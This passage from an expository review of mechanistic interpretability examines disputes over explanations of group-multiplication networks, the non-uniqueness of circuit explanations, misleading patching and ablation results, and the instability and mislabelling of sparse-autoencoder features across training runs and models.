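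The evidence looked strong. In the main S5 network, the traces of the standard and "sign" representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The sign representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The lookup weights lay almost entirely in the space these two representations span, and Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (about 4.8). Removing only the components for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ changed nothing. The researchers found the same pattern in seven groups and two architectures, with four random seeds for each. However, they had worked out how the neurons could do the multiplication in step 2 only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

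Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the sum inside a neuron is made of parts that take only a few distinct values, which match cosets. One coset of S5 consists of the 24 rearrangements of five items that move the item in place 1 to place 5.

A neuron can detect this coset without any matrices. It gives $b$ one of the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, depending on where $b$ moves the item in place 1. It gives $a$ the negative of the value for the place whose item $a$ moves to place 5. If $b$ moves the item from place 1 to place 2, and $a$ moves it from place 2 to place 5, the two values cancel and $ab$ belongs to the coset. If the places don't match, the sum is not zero, but ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with reversed signs has to respond to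 them. An active neuron therefore rules out one coset. With 25 combinations of starting place and final place, the network can rule out every answer but one.

Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6 (rearrangements of six items), over 99% of neurons concentrated at least partly on cosets, and most of these did so almost perfectly. In 126 of the S5 networks, removing the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged.

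Much of the evidence for matrices also fits cosets. The trace in step 3 counts the items that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place. This equals the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, which is also the number of these simple cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce the same pattern of logits as one that computed traces. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They also reported that they could not find the lookup table or the matrix multiplication for any representation except the sign.

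| Observation | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the traces of a few representations | Predicted | Also follows |
| Each neuron draws on a single representation | Predicted | Only partly explained |
| Each neuron's inputs take one value per coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | Not predicted | Predicted |

### How a third team settled it

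Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Both had missed how the neurons work together. The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses two of them, $v$ and $v'$, together with a vector $p$ that all the neurons of the circuit share:

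$$l(a) = v^\top\rho(a)\,p, \qquad r(b) = -p^\top\rho(b)\,v', \qquad u(c) = -v^\top\rho(c)\,v'$$

With one neuron for each of the 25 pairs, the circuit's output simplifies to

$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{v,\,v'} v^\top\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[p^\top(v - v')\big]$$

When $c = ab$, the matrix in the middle is the identity. If the vectors have length 1, the product of a vector with itself is 1 and with any other vector in the set is −1/4. Let $S$ be the sum of all the ReLU factors. The right answer scores $S/4$, because the ReLU factor is zero whenever $v = v'$. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some $v'$ onto a different $v$, and each such pair lowers the score by 5/4 of its ReLU factor. The right answer therefore scores highest, even though the network doesn't carry out a general matrix multiplication.

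This explains both sets of measurements. The weights come from entries of $\rho$, as Chughtai's team saw. A rearrangement can only send $v$ to one of five vectors, so the weights also take one value per coset, as Stander's team saw. Wu and colleagues prove that neither property implies the other, and that a function with both must have the new structure. Their account also explains why the networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai's team. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

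A good fit to known results does not test an explanation. The earlier coset explanation had also passed a series of intervention experiments, and Stander's team wrote that they became confident in the mechanism only after these experiments. Wu's team repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so it has no useful cosets and the coset explanation cannot apply. Each figure is an average over 128 runs.

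| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander) | Accuracy on addition mod 53 (Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the lookup tables for $a$ and $b$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

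Every effect went in the same direction in both kinds of network. Replacing ReLU with $|x|$ lowered the loss in both, although Stander's team had offered that result as evidence specific to cosets. Wu's team give a simpler reason: ReLU($x$) equals $(x + |x|)/2$, and in their circuit the $x/2$ parts add up to zero. Switching to $|x|$ therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. The interventions were repeatable and could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it over other accounts.

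To separate the explanations, Wu's team turned each one into a proof about accuracy. If an explanation really captures how the network works, it should let someone guarantee the network's accuracy without trying every input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
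3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can stray from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

A false explanation cannot produce an inflated guarantee, because step 3 lowers the guarantee for every difference between the explanation and the real weights. On 100 networks trained on S5, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. Using the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Using the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

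A guarantee of 0% does not refute an account. To build the coset proof, Wu's team had to assume the worst about everything the account leaves open, and they concede that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. In many of the networks with no guarantee, $p$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing, so the unified account did not describe them. Yet all 100 networks showed the patterns that the first two teams had reported, including networks whose algorithm nobody has fully explained.

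Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for continuous public review, since both original papers had passed peer review. They describe the two papers as partially correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. That seems too pessimistic, because Wu's team compared the findings and showed exactly how they fit together. Neither original paper included a test that a network with a different algorithm would fail.

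### How many explanations can pass?

The group dispute ended with a single account that fit the evidence, at least for half the networks, but nothing guarantees this in general. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could single out one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability similarly single out one explanation.

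The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms give the right answer. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then combines the results. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation has to identify which one the network follows and where each step happens.

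The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. They first started from circuits, deleting every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions would give perfect accuracy. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

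The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

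These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some pairs may differ only in a redundant neuron. But the two XOR algorithms differ in substance, and both got a perfect score. They also think that choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and having one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

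Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to steer a model's output can take the same attitude.

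The comparison with physics holds only as long as the explanations agree. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every experiment, but two accounts of a network may agree on the tested inputs and differ on others. An auditor also needs more than control over the network. If either of two circuits can produce a harmful behaviour, an auditor who finds one and sees that it is inactive has learned little about whether the behaviour will occur. The evidence has to rule out any alternative explanation that would change the auditor's decision, though it need not establish a unique explanation in every detail.

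### When an intervention misleads

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's internal values instead of a whole component. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change a network's answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

This can happen in a toy network with three hidden values, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The network copies its input through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in a value from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. This changes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1. The new values are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.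 This is the output for $x = 5$, even though the patch did not change $h_3$, the only value that normally carries the input to the output.

Makelov's team found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that shifted the model's name prediction when they patched it. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. Removing that part should have made no difference, so the drop suggested that the patch relied on a dormant pathway. A direction in the residual stream, where earlier work had traced the signal, kept most of its effect under the same check.

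Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. They also argued, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that the explanations could still be used to predict and control the model. Méloux's team consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal. That is reasonable if the goal is control, but a claim about the mechanism in normal use still needs separate evidence that the model relies on the patched direction. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in 2026 raise the same problem in newer models.

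Ablation can also understate a component's importance. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads compensated for the ablated Name Movers. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated, and they named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and its size varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

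Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later head adds an extra 1.5 when the first one is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. A researcher who ablates it while holding the later components at their original values will measure the full 2.0. Both results are correct, but 0.5 is how much the model depends on the head, and 2.0 is how much the head contributes when the model is intact. If a paper reports only one of these numbers, readers may mistake it for the other.

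Apparent repair after a component is removed can occur without another component compensating for the loss. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this repair to the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one component's contribution can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains.

Editing a model seems to offer a more direct test, because someone who knows where a fact is stored should be able to change it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to locate facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored its internal values one site at a time. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject,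 did the most to recover the answer. They then changed the weights of one such layer, and the model gave the new fact even when they reworded the prompt, which seemed to confirm the tracing.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at the layers identified by tracing. For each fact, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer, and found essentially no relationship. Edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not identified. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing was somewhat informative for one variant of the editing task, but even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

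This does not show that tracing is wrong, because tracing finds where restoring information is enough to bring back an answer, while an edit only has to override that answer somewhere before the output. Makelov's team suggested that the mismatch arises because the type of edit Meng's team used acts much like a patch along one direction, so it too can work through a pathway that did not carry the original fact. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the edited location can control the answer, but weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

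Localisation may still help when researchers base it on a fuller account of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) compared editing the components that look up a fact with editing components that other methods had selected for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, and the model relearned the removed facts more slowly. Both are tougher tests than checking whether the edited model repeats the new fact.

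### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. This happened because the researchers had tested many small brain regions without allowing for the results that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Methods such as saliency maps and sparse autoencoders give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed the same for causal abstraction with flexible maps. The paper also reports a small demonstration in which the researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model, and ran 300 film-review sentences through it. They found correlations between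 some of its internal values and whether a review was positive that passed the usual threshold for significance.

Luck easily explains this. With 260 separate comparisons, for example, about 13 should pass a 5% threshold by luck, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove most or all of them. The other half of the demonstration, in which a simple classifier trained on the random network's internal values predicted sentiment better than chance, is harder to dismiss. Even random layers pass on some information about which words are in the sentence, and a classifier can learn to use it. The result is real, but it isn't evidence of what BERT learned in training.

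The paper separates four problems that people often treat as one:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The estimate is noisy | Another sample of prompts gives another circuit |
| No allowed explanation fits well | The network computes something that no small circuit can capture |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Both XOR algorithms score perfectly |
| The measurement does not match the claim | A successful edit serves as evidence of where a fact is stored |

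More data helps with the first problem but not the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the third problem to two sources. Methods that only predict something from internal values suffer from underspecification, where many predictors fit the same data. Limiting the complexity of explanations reduces this. Causal methods suffer from overdetermination, where a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own, as in self-repair. Simpler explanations don't help with overdetermination, but more targeted interventions can.

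The researchers' main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, a simplified model that should answer a defined set of questions about the network. A study has to state which questions it covers, what kinds of explanation it allows, and how it measures errors. For the IOI circuit, the questions could be how certain ablations affect the output on a certain set of prompts. The allowed explanations would be subsets of attention heads, and the error could be the gap in logit difference. The study should then report its uncertainty and compare the result with an explicit alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. Randomising only one block of layers can show whether a finding depends on that block, and using a checkpoint from partway through training can show whether it depends on later training.

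The researchers themselves call the comparison with a random network a low bar, and the group dispute illustrates why. A network with random weights cannot multiply rearrangements, so it would not have reproduced the pattern of high and low accuracies in Stander's interventions, and the coset account would have passed the comparison easily. The control that exposed the weakness was a trained network that performed its task well by a different algorithm. Such controls are harder to build for language models, because a researcher needs a second model whose mechanism is already known to differ.

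## Do features found by sparse autoencoders recur?

Researchers get features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and training it again on the same language model can produce a different set of features. Attention heads and MLP layers, by contrast, are part of the network's design, so researchers who disagree about a circuit at least agree on the available parts.

### What a feature claim says

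An SAE takes one internal vector $h$ from the language model, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder computes an activation $z_i$ for each feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$, which has length 1, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. In the standard version, training minimises

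$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between it and the second term. The second penalises total activation, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both reconstruct $h$ exactly, but the penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty, because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

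Saying that a model has a coffee feature is partly a claim that a particular direction is a real unit of the model's activations, not a product of one SAE's training. Every direction exists geometrically, so pointing to one doesn't support the claim. Repeated failures to find the direction using SAEs with different starting values would weaken the claim, as would equally convincing features from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. A single failure is weaker evidence because an SAE can learn only a limited number of features and may miss a real one.

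The other claim is that the label describes the feature correctly. If a feature is labelled "coffee", strong activation on text unrelated to coffee would count against the label, and so would a failure to activate on text about coffee. Barez and colleagues add three tests that intervene on the feature. Ablating it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour, and its effect should match the concept without affecting other concepts.

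Another language model writes most labels after reading passages where the feature is active. A model then uses each label to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. A high score therefore shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the output.

### Changing only the random seed

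An SAE's weights start at random values set by a seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and described its training runs as robust to the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked whether SAEs with different seeds learn the same individual features. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

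They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

An SAE's features have no meaningful order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

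A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. The two vectors are still far from identical, because only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The percentage of features counted as shared also depends on the threshold. If five features have best matches of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.30, then 60% are shared at a threshold of 0.7, 80% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.8. The pairing rule matters much less. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they took each feature's nearest neighbour.

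They then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the features in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a label score of 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other original SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses features that people could understand. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

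Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, which means that about 75% of one SAE's features had a match in another, compared with 42% in the earlier study. Possible reasons for the gap are that they matched only decoder vectors, used dictionaries half the size, and studied a different model at a different point in the network.

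The type of SAE also matters. In the table, stable features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of variation in the internal values that the reconstruction captures.

| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
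| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of $k$ at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At this level of sparsity, the more stable types of SAE reconstruct the model's activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more stable than TopK ones. They think earlier work on GPT-2 reported overlaps above 90% because it used standard SAEs and smaller dictionaries. In the TopK runs, more training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

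These experiments kept the training text fixed, but the choice of text can also matter. In the refusal example from Lee and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found the feature with an SAE trained on chat-format text but not with one trained on web text. An auditor with only the web-text SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

### Should features have to be consistent?

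Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should treat consistency across training runs as an essential test of an SAE. If features recurred, researchers could reuse labels instead of starting again with each new SAE, and outsiders would have more reason to trust features learned from private data. Song and colleagues propose measuring consistency by finding the best one-to-one pairing of features from two runs and averaging the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. They report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and they found that higher scores went with more similar descriptions of the paired features.

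An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with quite different answers to Paulo and Belrose's question, because it doesn't determine what fraction of their features the SAEs share. If every pair of features had a cosine similarity of 0.8, all the pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would still be 0.80, but only 50% would pass.

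Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, where each data point combined three of them. The TopK SAE's directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Two random sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE had recovered very little. In real models the ranking was reversed, and standard SAEs were the more stable type.

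The likely reason is that the artificial test gave the TopK SAE the right dictionary size and value of $k$. Song and colleagues argue mathematically that two SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from order and scale, if sparsity is exact, reconstruction is perfect and the data are sufficiently varied. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, and the TopK SAE in the table left over 10% of the variance unexplained, so the argument doesn't guarantee consistency for the SAEs people use.

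Another response is to stop expecting a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the model's activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present the features as one valid approximate decomposition, but still want papers to report stability across seeds and the shares of features that never activate or that duplicate others.

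Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that different dictionaries can describe the same structure. Individual unstable features did not recur, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region in every run. To test whether this kind of shared structure could cause instability, they built artificial data with 80 separate directions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane. A claim about the plane could therefore replicate even if a claim about one feature in it did not. The researchers do not say that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

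Unstable features also contributed less on average. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described surface patterns such as parts of words. But a feature that matters only in rare situations can have little effect on an average over ordinary text, and an auditor may care about those situations.

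A practical remedy is to combine training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It contained far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs first.

Recurrence alone does not prove that a feature is a real unit, because an SAE can make the same mistake with every seed. One such mistake is feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" separately. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by folding "starts with L" into its "lion" feature, so that its "starts with L" feature does not activate on that word. Every training run rewards sparsity, so the same error could recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs with similar performance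 do not necessarily share features.

### Interpretable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the label scores on networks that had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, which removed all information about the token's identity. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict which tokens activated that feature.

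In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, features from the trained network scored higher. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, whose label scores differed between trained and random single-layer networks.

As with the random BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the activations of these random networks still encode the input words. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds only to "lion", and the label "the word lion" will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the spread in trained networks grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more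 abstract.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title emphasizes the metrics, and Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. They allow that an SAE might correctly describe the simple processing a random network does. In that case the label would be right, but it would not be evidence of something the network learned.

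Seed stability was a better check than label scores when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized copy of GPT-2. Features could still get high label scores, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply. Good reconstruction doesn't reliably show that an SAE has found the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

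### Repeating Anthropic's work on Llama 3.1

The best-known features come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which described millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers also steered the model by turning features up or down to change its output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

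The basic results replicated. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese text, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but the model wrote about coffee when the researchers turned the feature up. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop. More abstract features, such as one for sadness and regret, also behaved consistently with their labels.

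Other features did not:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Also active on "coffin"; turning it down made the model avoid that word and use ones like "casket" |
| Climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.67% of all tokens |
| Tennis and related terms | Changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2 |
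| Effects of coffee on health | Changed the favourite drink to coffee at strength 5, but to hot tea at strengths 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Made the model's example of a bird an American robin, never a pigeon |

The coffin case is the clearest refutation of a label, because both the activations and the intervention indicate that the feature responds to the letters "coff". The tennis case is weaker evidence because the paper gives only one 70-token output for each strength. Each output was sampled with some randomness, so a slight change in the probabilities could have changed the sport from baseball to soccer. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would show whether the feature really makes soccer more likely at low strength.

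Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different descriptions, so Ronge and colleagues chose a set of ten terms to fit each one. Only two of the five sets drew their strongest response from the intended feature. One of the other features, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison".

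The comparison with Anthropic's work has several limits. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features for one layer, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE. A larger dictionary might have had separate features for coffee and coffins. Steering strengths also aren't comparable, because Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, whereas the Llama study multiplied the feature's direction by the strength itself. Finally, the models differ, so Ronge and colleagues had to assume that similar models learn similar features.

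The study therefore replicates the general claim that SAEs can find some interpretable features that steer a model. It neither confirms nor refutes any particular feature found in Claude. Anthropic's researchers had already written that not all their features were cleanly interpretable, so a few bad labels do not contradict them, but they do show that labels need checking. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they cannot estimate how common the failures are, but they argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for a safety tool.

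### The dispute over usefulness

If SAE features are only a useful decomposition, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this, in which they used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes trained directly on the model's activations. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

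In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as a basis for probes in difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to help. SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also suggest that better reconstruction may not improve results on practical tasks.

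These two negative results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both results also concern detection, and Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs help with other tasks. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. SAEs may therefore still be useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they lose to probes at detecting known ones.

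Defenders of SAEs have focused on steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) adds "If You Select the Right Features" in its full title, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Lee and colleagues also mention Sieve, a project in which intervening on features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's work on code. These claims can be true even if probes are better at detection.

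How features are selected matters because a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote in Anthropic's work, where the effect of ablating a feature correlated much better with an estimate of its influence on the output than with its activation. Choosing features by their effect on the output should therefore improve steering. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and keeps the best will also pick some that worked by luck, so the comparison with a baseline is fair only on prompts that weren't used to choose the features.

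## Do findings hold in other models, including closed ones?

The Llama 3.1 study of Anthropic's features tested a different model from the one the original claims were about. Such a test can count against a claim only if the claim extends to other models, and papers often leave that unstated.

| What the claim is about | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies names | A failed intervention on GPT-2 small |
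| A model family | Every Pythia model that can do the IOI task uses Name Mover heads | One such Pythia model that does the task without them |
| Language models in general | Every transformer trained on ordinary text develops heads that continue repeated sequences | One such transformer without them |

If a researcher looks for Name Movers in another model and finds none, the claim about GPT-2 small still stands, because it covers only that model. One model that solves the task without Name Movers is enough to refute the claim that all language models use them. A claim about most language models is harder to refute, because that takes a sample of models. The researcher also has to rule out other explanations for not finding Name Movers. The smallest Pythia model studied for the IOI task never learned it, so the absence of a circuit there is not evidence about how other models do it.

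### When two circuits count as the same

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for extending a finding from one model to another. He describes a trained model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, any of which can differ in a second model. Interpretability researchers mostly use whatever models have been released, whereas researchers in other sciences choose a sample to represent a population. It is unclear what population the released models represent.

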